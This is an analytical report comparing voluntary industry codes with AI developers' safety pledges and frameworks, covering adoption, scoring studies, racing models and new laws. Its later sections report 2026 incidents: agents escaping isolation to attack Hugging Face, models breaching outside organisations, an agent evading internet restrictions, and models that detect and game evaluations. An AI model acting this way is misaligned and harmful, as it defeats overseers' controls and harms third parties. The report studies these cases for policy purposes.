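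Rainforest Action Network found no clear difference between signatories and other banks in their business with companies pursuing new coal. These companies accounted for 15 to 39 per cent of deals at the ten largest banks in the sector, depending on the bank. Three signatories published how many transactions had triggered the checks, 18 in all, and none reported turning one down. The other signatories gave no figures. Three days after the launch, JPMorgan told American Municipal Power, which was planning a coal plant in Ohio, that the Principles did not prevent the bank from financing the company's projects. The company later cancelled the plant after its estimated cost more than tripled. It also owned part of a larger coal project in Illinois, which several signatories later helped to raise money.

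Rainforest Action Network opposed all new coal plants and had campaigned against these banks, so it was unlikely to judge them generously. Its comparison also did not adjust for differences between the banks' clients, whereas King and Lenox's had adjusted for differences between chemical plants. But the banks published nothing that would support a more favourable view. BankTrack's *Meek Principles for a Tough Climate* (2009) assessed the text of the rules and similarly concluded that they amounted to a set of procedures that had not stopped signatories from financing new coal plants. BankTrack was just as critical of a broader rival code, the Climate Principles, which three banks and two insurers had endorsed in December 2008.

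The founders of the Carbon Principles had expected federal carbon rules to make the code obsolete. Congress never passed the cap they were preparing for, and there seems to be no public account of when the banks stopped applying the code. American banks later wrote separate coal policies. Capital & Main's *Dirty Money* reports that Bank of America had a policy against directly funding most new coal plants until December 2023, when it replaced the ban with enhanced due diligence. The procedure in the Carbon Principles was also called "enhanced diligence," so Bank of America, a signatory, had moved beyond the code and then returned to something like it.

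### The norm life cycle applied to companies

Several scholars have used Finnemore and Sikkink's stages to describe how companies came to accept social responsibilities. In *Making corporate social responsibility a global concern*, Segerlund dates the norm's emergence to the 1970s, credits activist organisations with bringing it to its tipping point, and dates its cascade to the 1990s, when new initiatives multiplied. This sequence differs from the theory in two respects. Activists were still driving events during the cascade, most visibly in the campaign against Nike, when the theory expects peer pressure to have taken over. Segerlund also describes internalization as only "incipient" some decades after the norm emerged.

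Schönbeck applies the norm life cycle to the Global Compact because theories that treat states' interests as fixed cannot explain why a code that failed in the 1980s succeeded in 1999. Schönbeck adds research on private authority to the theory, because companies can make rules as well as follow them, and considers a norm entrepreneur's power as well as its persuasiveness. Annan could put a proposal to the world's business leaders at Davos, while the developing countries that wanted binding rules could not impose them.

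Finnemore and Sikkink's account of motives needs a bigger change to fit companies. Their norm entrepreneurs act largely from empathy or conviction, but King and Lenox offer a plainer explanation for companies like DuPont. A large, well-known chemical firm suffers so much from the industry's bad name that improving it is worth the cost, even if smaller firms contribute nothing. That would also explain why Citi helped to start both banking codes. King and Lenox don't rule out conviction, since they measured which firms joined and not what their managers believed.

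Companies may also seek legitimacy earlier than the life cycle suggests. In the chemical industry, dirtier firms were already more likely to be members in 1990, and King and Lenox found little difference between the 1990 members and the firms that joined over the next six years. Firms seeking protection from critics may have been among the first to join.

### What went with spread and what went with effect

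The codes that spread furthest either helped members to do business or required very little of them. Exporters could use an ISO 14001 certificate with foreign customers, and project lenders needed terms that their syndicate partners would accept. Joining the Global Compact took little more than a commitment and an annual report. The Carbon Principles brought in no business, and their light requirements were not enough to attract members. Responsible Care came with membership of a trade association that firms also valued for other reasons.

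Voluntary codes seem to have changed firms' conduct where someone outside the industry checked on them. King and Lenox suggest that codes may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who can find out what a firm does and have no stake in protecting it. Nuclear operators faced a regulator that could close a plant, and ISO 14001 has outside auditors. The threat of law alone did not have the same effect. Chemical companies feared new regulation and the Carbon Principles banks expected it, but neither code produced a measurable improvement among its members.

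Six cases are too few to establish any of this firmly. The nuclear operators also had little competition, and the firms that sought ISO 14001 certificates may already have been cleaner than others.

| Code | Outside checks | Sanctions | Buyer or lender pressure | Threat of law | Spread | Effect on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equator Principles | Reviews that each bank arranges | For missing reports or fees | Strong in syndicates | Weak | 126 institutions in June 2026; most large project lending | Unclear; no comparison with similar projects |
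| Responsible Care, 1990s | None required | Expulsion possible but never used | Some, through members' checks on suppliers | Strong after Bhopal | A tenth of US firms, a third of plants; 45 countries by 2000 | Members improved no faster than others |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Its own assessments, backed by the regulator | Regulator can close a plant | Little | Law already in force | A small group of operators | Lower accident risk, in Rees's judgement |
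| ISO 14001 | Third-party audits | None for high pollution alone | Strong through trade | Varies by country | 129,199 organisations by 2006 | Certified firms polluted less on average |
| Global Compact | None | Removal for not reporting | Weak | Weak | Thousands of companies | Disputed and hard to measure |
| Carbon Principles | None | None | Weak | Strong, but the law never came | Six banks | No visible change in coal finance |

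## How AI safety commitments have spread among developers

Between July 2023 and February 2025, forty companies signed at least one of three AI safety pledges. Twelve of them have also published a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities a developer tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Signing a pledge requires little of a company, as it did with the UN Global Compact, while a framework gives outsiders something to check, so counting the two separately is useful.

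### Three pledges

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to have testers attack their models in search of faults (a practice called red-teaming) and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eight more companies signed that September. Apple followed in July 2024, after it had launched AI features of its own, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

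The White House broadened the commitments between the first two rounds. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that trailed the leaders could sign without taking on any obligations. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. Some signatories still largely do not develop models, so a promise to protect model weights means little for them. The Equator Principles similarly attracted a few institutions that did no project finance.

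On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies promised to decide which risks they would treat as intolerable and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The signatories listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* included Naver and Samsung of South Korea, Mistral of France and Zhipu of China. The UK government added more companies to its page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025) reported that day that the chipmaker Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic and the Chinese developer 01.AI had joined. MiniMax, also Chinese, was a fourth addition.

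In December 2024, 17 companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), among them Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect training data and tell the public about their models' limits. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones because the wording is so similar. But the Chinese signatories did not promise to set red lines and say what they would do if they reached them, which was the main point of the Seoul commitments.

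| Pledge | Organiser | First signatories | Joined later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | US government | 7 in July 2023 | 8 in September 2023; Apple in July 2024 | 16 |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | British and South Korean governments | 16 in May 2024 | 4, by February 2025 | 20 |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments | China AI Industry Alliance | 17 in December 2024 | None recorded | 17 |

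The White House, Seoul and Chinese pledges have 53 signatures from 40 companies, because ten companies signed both the White House and Seoul pledges, and Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax signed both the Seoul and Chinese ones. The number of signatories to the Chinese pledge had not grown by February 2026, when China Daily reported the figure from the latest International AI Safety Report.

### Twelve published frameworks

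METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every public version of these frameworks. The table uses Zhu's dates, except for OpenAI, whose first framework was a beta version. The last column totals the entries in a checklist from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which covers nine elements such as capability thresholds, a testing schedule and conditions for halting development. METR used the versions in force in December 2025.

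| Developer | First framework | Nearest summit | Elements present, of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Six weeks before Bletchley Park | 9 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 (beta) | Weeks after Bletchley Park | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | Four days before Seoul | 9 |
| Naver | 17 June 2024 | Four weeks after Seoul | 5 |
| Magic | 2 July 2024 | Six weeks after Seoul | 7 |
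| Meta | 3 February 2025 | A week before Paris | 9 |
| G42 | 6 February 2025 | Four days before Paris | 9 |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | Two days before Paris | 9 |
| Amazon | 9 February 2025 | The day before Paris | 8 |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 (draft) | First day of Paris | 6 |
| Cohere | 11 February 2025 | Last day of Paris | 4 |
| Nvidia | 17 February 2025 | Six days after Paris | 5 |

All twelve companies are among the 20 Seoul signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* page also covers the other eight. IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu had published no framework. Zhu's corpus, completed in September 2026, contains the same twelve developers.

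Some published figures suggest faster growth. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025. By Zhu's dates, seven companies published their first framework that year and three others revised one. The count of 12 also leaves out developers that did not sign the Seoul commitments. For example, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published a framework with Concordia AI in July 2025 (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*).

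### The Paris deadline

The first versions of the twelve frameworks appeared over 17 months, but seven came within 15 days, around the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. Google DeepMind also released the second version of its framework that month. By the end of the summit, ten of the 16 original Seoul signatories had kept their promise to publish a framework. The other six still have not published one.

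The timing of the February burst fits better with companies meeting a date set by governments than with pressure from peers. Peer pressure should have kept adoption going, because companies without a framework then had more peers with one than ever before, but adoption stopped after Nvidia. By contrast, several arrangers a year kept joining the Equator Principles long after the launch. The February pattern is closest to the theory of pre-emption, in which adoption bunches around official pressure, though here the officials had asked for the frameworks.

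The norm life cycle can also be made to fit, but the deadline explains the timing without any tipping point, because the companies had known about it for nine months. At the end of 2024, five of the 20 eventual signatories, or a quarter, had published a framework. Among the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, the share was half. Someone looking for a tipping point at a third could get that share by choosing a group of companies between these two in size.

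Adoption may also have stopped because few companies were left to adopt a framework. Every leading American developer had one by then, and the companies without one were mostly Chinese or smaller. A dozen cases are too few to tell this explanation apart from the deadline losing its effect, and both may be true.

The first three frameworks look more like the early stage of the norm life cycle. METR proposed the idea, Anthropic adopted it first, and its two closest rivals followed over the next eight months, all before companies promised in Seoul to publish frameworks. Three summits took place within 15 months, so almost any publication date would be fairly close to one, as these were. Only Google DeepMind's framework, published four days before the Seoul summit, came out close enough to suggest a link.

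In China, 17 companies signed at once, which suggests that the organiser mattered more than the example of peers. The Industry Alliance works under the guidance of the industry ministry, and its earlier recommendations and pledge, from 2019 and 2020, became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs may therefore be preparing for a rule it expects, which fits DiMaggio and Powell's coercive pressure better than a cascade. The organisers of the Seoul commitments had also approached Chinese companies, but only Zhipu signed at the time. 01.AI and MiniMax joined the Seoul list about two months after signing the Chinese one. Singer observes that China often launches a domestic version of an idea shortly before accepting the international one.

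It is less clear whether the Chinese pledge is holding. Elmgren and colleagues say that the alliance's pledge reappeared, slightly expanded, in July 2025 without DeepSeek. A reader commented under their article that the July document was only a plan for future work, which companies had not yet been asked to sign, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original commitments. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but the disagreement is a reason not to conclude that DeepSeek has withdrawn.

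### The threat of regulation

The desire to prevent legislation is much easier to find among AI developers than among the banks that founded the Equator Principles, which do not seem to have acted for that reason. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, note that the American commitments came after several congressional hearings and a White House meeting with company chiefs. The July 2023 signatories also said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

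The simplest version of this theory predicts that companies lose interest once the threat of regulation fades. But seven companies published frameworks within a month after the new American administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. European law may have motivated them, since the European Union had already passed its AI Act, which places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They had also promised a framework in front of other governments, and breaking that promise at the Paris summit would have been embarrassing.

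Some developers have wanted a law. Anthropic endorsed the California act that now obliges large developers to publish a framework, and praised its flexibility in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). The endorsement makes sense for a company that already bears the cost of a framework and would like its competitors to bear it too, as half of the Equator founders did when they asked for a common standard. A company that had adopted a framework only to prevent such a law would have had no reason to endorse it. Now that the law requires frameworks, new ones will be poor evidence of voluntary spread.

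### A template still in draft

AI developers had no template as mature as the IFC standards that the banks adopted. For the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the UK government published a list of safety processes, such as model evaluations, security controls and monitoring for misuse. It called the list an early contribution to the discussion. METR has since written sample frameworks and offers to help developers with their own.

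Companies adopted safety frameworks without a finished template, so the contents vary. Every signatory of the Equator Principles accepts the same text, whereas the twelve developers each wrote their own. Cohere and Nvidia emphasise risks in particular areas of use rather than only catastrophes. Six of the twelve frameworks have all nine elements on METR's checklist, and Cohere's has four. The checklist records only whether an element is present, so two frameworks with the same score may differ greatly in strength.

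The frameworks differ more than one would expect if companies had mainly copied the most respected developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) estimates that a developer that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score three times the current median. Later frameworks are not consistently thinner either. The first five average 7.8 elements and the seven from February 2025 average 7.1, a difference too small to mean much with so few companies.

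### Campaigners, customers and staff

Campaigners against AI developers have a harder task on catastrophic risks than those who targeted Citigroup and ABN Amro, because no model has yet caused a catastrophe they can point to. They also lack the short chain from cause to harm that Finnemore and Sikkink thought would help a norm, and the harm is mostly in the future.

Accounts of how developers adopted their commitments mention no consumer boycott like the one against Citigroup. The non-profits in this field mostly persuade and monitor. METR fits Finnemore and Sikkink's description of norm entrepreneurs better than the Rainforest Action Network did, because METR relied on experts inside the companies to take up its idea. The Midas Project does monitoring work like BankTrack's, logging changes to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones.

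Companies care how their commitments look. The Chinese signatories called such promises "key to earning the trust of the global community". These statements have the same weakness as the reasons banks gave in 2003, because the companies wrote them for publicity. The average customer has little at stake in most of what a framework covers. An insurer that buys a model to process claims cares whether the model leaks customer data, but does not bear the loss if somebody else uses it to make a weapon. By contrast, a bank that helps finance a dam loses its own money when protesters close the dam.

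Staff could influence developers more than customers do. A few companies compete for the same researchers, many of whom worry about the risks, and someone who disapproves of one employer can move to another. This pressure would leave little public evidence, and no published study seems to have tested whether it led any company to write a framework.

### When rivals stay out

Shared loans gave banks more reason to join the Equator Principles as more of their partners did. AI developers rarely share a product, and when they race to release models, each can have less reason to adopt a safety framework as more of its rivals do. Suppose ten developers are about to release a model with a valuable new ability. Those with a strict framework release it two months late because they finish their tests and safeguards first. In those two months customers spend 60 units on the new ability, divided equally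 among the developers who released on time. If *k* of a developer's nine rivals have adopted the framework, staying out earns it 60 / (10 − *k*). That is 6 if no rival has adopted, 12 if five have, and 60 if all nine have.

Suppose also that adopting brings a good reputation worth 11. The first five developers gain by adopting, because staying out would earn each of them 10 or less. The sixth would give up 12 to gain 11, so it stays out, and adoption stops at half the industry. This can happen without any developer changing its mind about safety, because each new adopter makes staying out more profitable for the rest.

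The numbers are invented, but the example shows why commitments that demand little might spread further than those that demand more. If the framework never delays a release, a developer gains nothing by staying out, so all ten adopt it. Most of the twelve companies published their frameworks before they had to decide whether to hold back a finished model because of one, so it is unclear from adoption alone how many would have accepted a delay. Some have since revised their frameworks to allow for competition. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without them, and Anthropic now promises to delay development only while it has a significant lead, according to Zhu.

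### Reasons to gain from a rival's safety

Leading developers have some reason to recruit their competitors to safety commitments, even while racing them. A serious accident at one company could bring strict laws or public hostility on all of them, as the Bhopal disaster did to the chemical industry. The same risk gives a company outside the commitments less reason to join, because that company benefits from the industry's good reputation either way.

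Membership can give companies information that outsiders don't get. If one developer discovers a way around a safeguard and tells the others, each can fix its own model. This sharing becomes more useful as more companies take part. The White House signatories promised to set up or join a forum for sharing such information. The Frontier Model Forum, which four of them founded in July 2023, now includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It has also published an account of what a safety framework should contain.

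Frameworks from the Forum's members include an average of 8.8 of METR's nine elements, compared with 6 for the other six developers. Its members also had the six highest scores on the White House commitments, according to Wang and colleagues. The Forum may have taught its members to do better, but it also recruited the largest and most closely watched developers, who would probably have written fuller frameworks anyway. The same doubt applies to banks that share loans. Microsoft helped to found the Forum but took more than 18 months to publish a framework, and did so two days before the Paris summit, so the deadline seems to have influenced it more than its membership did.

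Chinese companies have their own forums. Nine of the 17 signatories of the Chinese pledge contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which recommends comparable safety tests and ways to check whether companies keep their commitments. DeepSeek and Zhipu are not listed as contributors.

Cloud providers are the closest equivalent to a signatory in a loan syndicate. Amazon and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models alongside their own, and either could refuse to host a model whose developer has no safety framework. Neither appears to require one, since both sell models from Mistral and DeepSeek. A large buyer such as a government could also require one in its contracts. Customer demands helped ISO 14001 spread, but asking for an auditor's certificate is much easier for a purchasing department than comparing twelve frameworks that developers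 wrote for themselves.

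## How far AI safety commitments bind

A list of signatories shows little about how AI developers or banks behave. The White House commitments of 2023 are the oldest of the three AI pledges, and researchers have since checked each company against them.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company stores the weights securely, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

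The 16 companies averaged 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). The other ten scored between 13 and 53, with Apple last. Five months earlier, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) had presented Apple's signature as further proof that the commitments were "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

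| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Eight companies make no such models and passed by default; the other eight averaged 84% |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do, which also helps to sell them |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Vague wording such as "protect children" |
| Information sharing | 53% | All 16 earned a point for joining a government consortium; only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared private information with the government |
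| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens to understand AI |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | The study gives both figures; they differ on whether Palantir scored 0 or 100 |

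These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights. But companies could not lose points for conduct that contradicted a commitment. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

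The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. To test this, a researcher could score documents the same companies published before July 2023, along with documents from developers that never signed, such as Mistral. King and Lenox used a similar comparison to find that Responsible Care had not sped up its members' improvement.

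Even full disclosure may not show what an AI model will do in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a developer can publish honest results that understate what its model will do. Banks do not have this problem, because a dam does not behave differently when a consultant inspects it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that transparency stops being the right remedy once a system can game its own evaluation.

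### What happened when promises became expensive

In its first safety framework, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise for any period when the company lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor reported the change under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic made the change under competitive pressure, and it did not follow any reported accident.

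The new rule requires a pause only from a developer with a "significant lead", so it doesn't apply in a close race, when it would matter most. Suppose a significant lead means six months. If the two leading developers are two months apart, neither has to pause, however dangerous its next model is. If one is eight months ahead, it has to pause, but it can do so for a while and still be ahead.

OpenAI did hold work back that year, several times, and so did Anthropic.

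| When (2026) | Company | What it held back | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work on its Astra model that did not meet stronger controls | It could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest cyber risk level in its framework |
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models meant for release; its largest planned training run of this kind, until 28 August | Its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July |
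| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests, and for several weeks its riskier training environments | Its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training had got around its internet restrictions |
| Late September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

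The dates and measures for August come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and news reports from the time by Reuters and Axios. Press Trust of India and the Associated Press reported the September pause. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the shelved release.

OpenAI's pause of 7 August is the best evidence that a written commitment can bind. Its framework requires safeguards for models at its top risk level, "Critical", during development as well as before release. OpenAI found that Astra might have reached that level and stopped the work that lacked those safeguards. But 18 days before the pause, it had learned that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. METR later found that about 700 of 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. A company without a framework might also have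 tightened its controls after such an attack. The framework also allowed OpenAI to release the model. OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, with its full cyber abilities open only to a small group.

Anthropic's August pause helps to separate the effect of promises from that of incidents. The company had given up its general promise to pause in February, but it still paused part of its training in August after its models had broken into other people's systems. Incidents therefore seem to explain the pauses better than promises do. The evidence is thin, because the pause was only partial and Anthropic's framework still contained other commitments.

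Outside pressure is harder to rule out in September, because by then a Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face breach was open and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several developers. Reports agree that OpenAI's widest pause followed an incident but disagree about which one prompted it. Press Trust of India traced it to the agent that evaded its internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

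The companies chose the length of these pauses and mostly described them in their own words. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and no outsider had to agree.

### A model of racing and pledging

A developer that keeps its safety promise may lose the race to a rival that breaks the same promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) identifies when a pledge can hold despite that risk.

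In the model, two developers race to complete *W* steps of development, and each works either safely or unsafely in every round. Safe work costs *c* and moves at speed 1, while unsafe work costs nothing extra and moves at a faster speed, *s*. In each round the two share a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, which they split if they tie. A developer that worked unsafely then loses everything with probability *p*, the risk of disaster.

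Han and colleagues set *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5, *W* = 100 and *B* = 10,000. Two safe developers each earn half the prize, worth 50 a round, plus half the market benefit, less the cost of safety, which comes to 51. An unsafe developer that beats a safe one finishes in two-thirds of the time, so the prize is worth 150 a round to it, and it takes 2.4 of the market benefit. It keeps these 152.4 only if it avoids disaster. With a 50 per cent risk, the average payoffs per round are:

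| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Work safely | 51 | 0.6 |
| Work unsafely | 76.2 | 38.5 |

With *s* at 1.5, developers face a dilemma when the risk of disaster is between about 33 per cent (1 − 1/*s*) and about 78 per cent (1 − 1/(3*s*)). Each earns more by working unsafely, whatever its rival does, yet both would earn more if both worked safely. Above that range, developers choose safety on their own. Below it, both earn more by taking the risk, and a rule that punishes all unsafe work reduces their earnings.

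In the model, the developers can then make a pledge before they start. The pledge takes effect only if both agree, and only a developer who agreed can be punished for breaking it. Han and colleagues consider five strategies and assume that developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

| Strategy | Agrees to the pledge | Works safely | Punishes a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | If the rival also agrees | Yes |
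| Passive member | Yes | If the rival also agrees | No |
| Cheat | Yes | Never | No |
| Refuser | No | Never | No |
| Loner | No | Always | No |

Enforcers do well in the lower part of the dilemma range. When two of them meet, each earns 51, less any small cost of making the pledge. A refuser gains no advantage over an enforcer, because the enforcer's promise is conditional. If the other side doesn't pledge, the enforcer races too and both earn 38.5.

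Cheats are the harder case, and the outcome depends on how much punishment slows both the cheat and the enforcer. If the cheat's speed falls by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5, and the enforcer's falls by 0.3, from 1 to 0.7, the enforcer moves faster. If the enforcer's speed also falls by 1, it stops while the cheat continues at 0.5, and some cheats survive. Han and colleagues found similar results when an outside institution did the punishing, though a weaker penalty did less to make the dilemma range safe.

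Risk-taking looks better in the model than it would to most people, because a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. At a risk of 20 per cent, two unsafe developers earn 61.6 each and two safe ones 51, so recklessness is the better outcome in the model. Safety would be better overall if each disaster also caused outsiders to lose more than 53 a round, about two-thirds of what the developer itself loses.

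The model also has only two players. If the other developer refuses to sign the pledge, an enforcer can respond by racing. With ten developers, an enforcer might face five that signed and four that did not, and it would have to be either safe or unsafe with all nine. Han and colleagues expect their broad results to hold for larger groups, but leave pledges among many players to future work.

In the model's terms, Anthropic's February rewrite moved the company some way from the loner's unconditional promise towards the enforcer's conditional one, which is more durable. But the rewrite lacks the rest of the enforcer's strategy. Anthropic's restraint depends on its lead, so a rival can't secure that restraint by promising its own, and nobody is penalised for cheating.

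### Penalties for banks and for developers

Banks that lend together come closer to the model's conditions than AI developers do. A signatory sees the loan documents and the consultant's reports, and can refuse to sign the loan. AI developers can't see their rivals' training runs, and usually learn of unsafe work only when something goes wrong in public, as it did at Hugging Face.

Rost uses a test of accountability that suits both industries. Outsiders must be able to observe conduct, and a competent body must be able to demand an explanation and impose consequences. He ranks the voluntary commitments of AI companies last for institutional design among the six arrangements he examines, although this is one analyst's rating. The Equator Principles partly pass, because a bank that failed to report could lose its membership. The White House and Seoul pledges have no membership, so a company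 that breaks one risks criticism and perhaps the departure of some staff.

Developers could act like the model's enforcers and punish one another by withholding cloud services or access to AI models. Competition law makes this risky, as it does for banks, which leaves punishment to institutions. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

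### From promise to law

The European Union has the strongest penalties. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has this risk. Developers must test these models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed a separate set of duties, on high-risk uses such as recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028.

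The Act states these duties broadly, and a code of practice published in July 2025 fills in the detail. Its safety chapter calls for a written framework with risk levels and safeguards, much like the ones companies had begun to write voluntarily in 2023. Signing the code is optional, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It had signed the White House and Seoul pledges, which gave regulators nothing to enforce. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

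California turned voluntary safety commitments into law more directly. Since 1 January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required developers with annual revenue above US$500 million to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to US$1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

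The company still decides what it promises, though, and it may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic replaced its pause pledge less than eight weeks after the law took effect, and nothing in the law discouraged the change. A rule that punishes broken promises without setting their content may even encourage companies to promise less. The penalty is also small, at most 0.2 per cent of revenue even for the smallest company covered.

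New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and WXXI News reported in October that developers would have to register from November. Illinois has added safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. In October, California enacted a process for validating AI auditors, which addresses a weakness of the Equator reviews, where each bank chooses its own reviewer.

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). None of the federal measures against state laws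 so far is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. In July 2025, US senators voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced in July 2026, it would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November to let more protective state laws stand. She had not yet released the full text. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) describes a panel on 1 December at which an industry representative, a privacy advocate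 and the Utah bill's author all wanted more oversight of AI but disagreed about whether federal law should override state laws.

### Custom as evidence of negligence

Voluntary standards may also acquire legal force without a new statute. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that they already have some, because American courts often consider an industry's customs when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. If most large developers test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, one that skips the tests will find it harder to defend itself after an accident.

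Following custom is not a complete defence either. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of reasonable care, even though most tugboats lacked one. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. A safeguard that costs a developer US$10 million and lowers the chance of a US$50 billion accident by one in a thousand would prevent US$50 million of expected harm. By the same reasoning, a court could find a developer negligent for not using it, even if no competitor does. Developers therefore could not protect themselves by all agreeing on a weak standard.

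The argument that liability law could make these commitments binding has gaps. The twelve published frameworks differ so much that a court may struggle to find any custom in them except that of having a framework. A victim could sue only after being harmed, and would have to trace the harm to the missing safeguard. Kierans and colleagues point out, in discussing nuclear power, that the damage from a catastrophe can exceed what any industry could pay. Liability also gives a company less reason to prevent an accident large enough to bankrupt it. Finally, companies may worry that a detailed framework would give plaintiffs a list of the precautions they considered feasible. That worry may also have slowed the spread of ISO 14001 in countries with many lawyers.

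### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after the summer's incidents and calls from developers' chief executives to slow down, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

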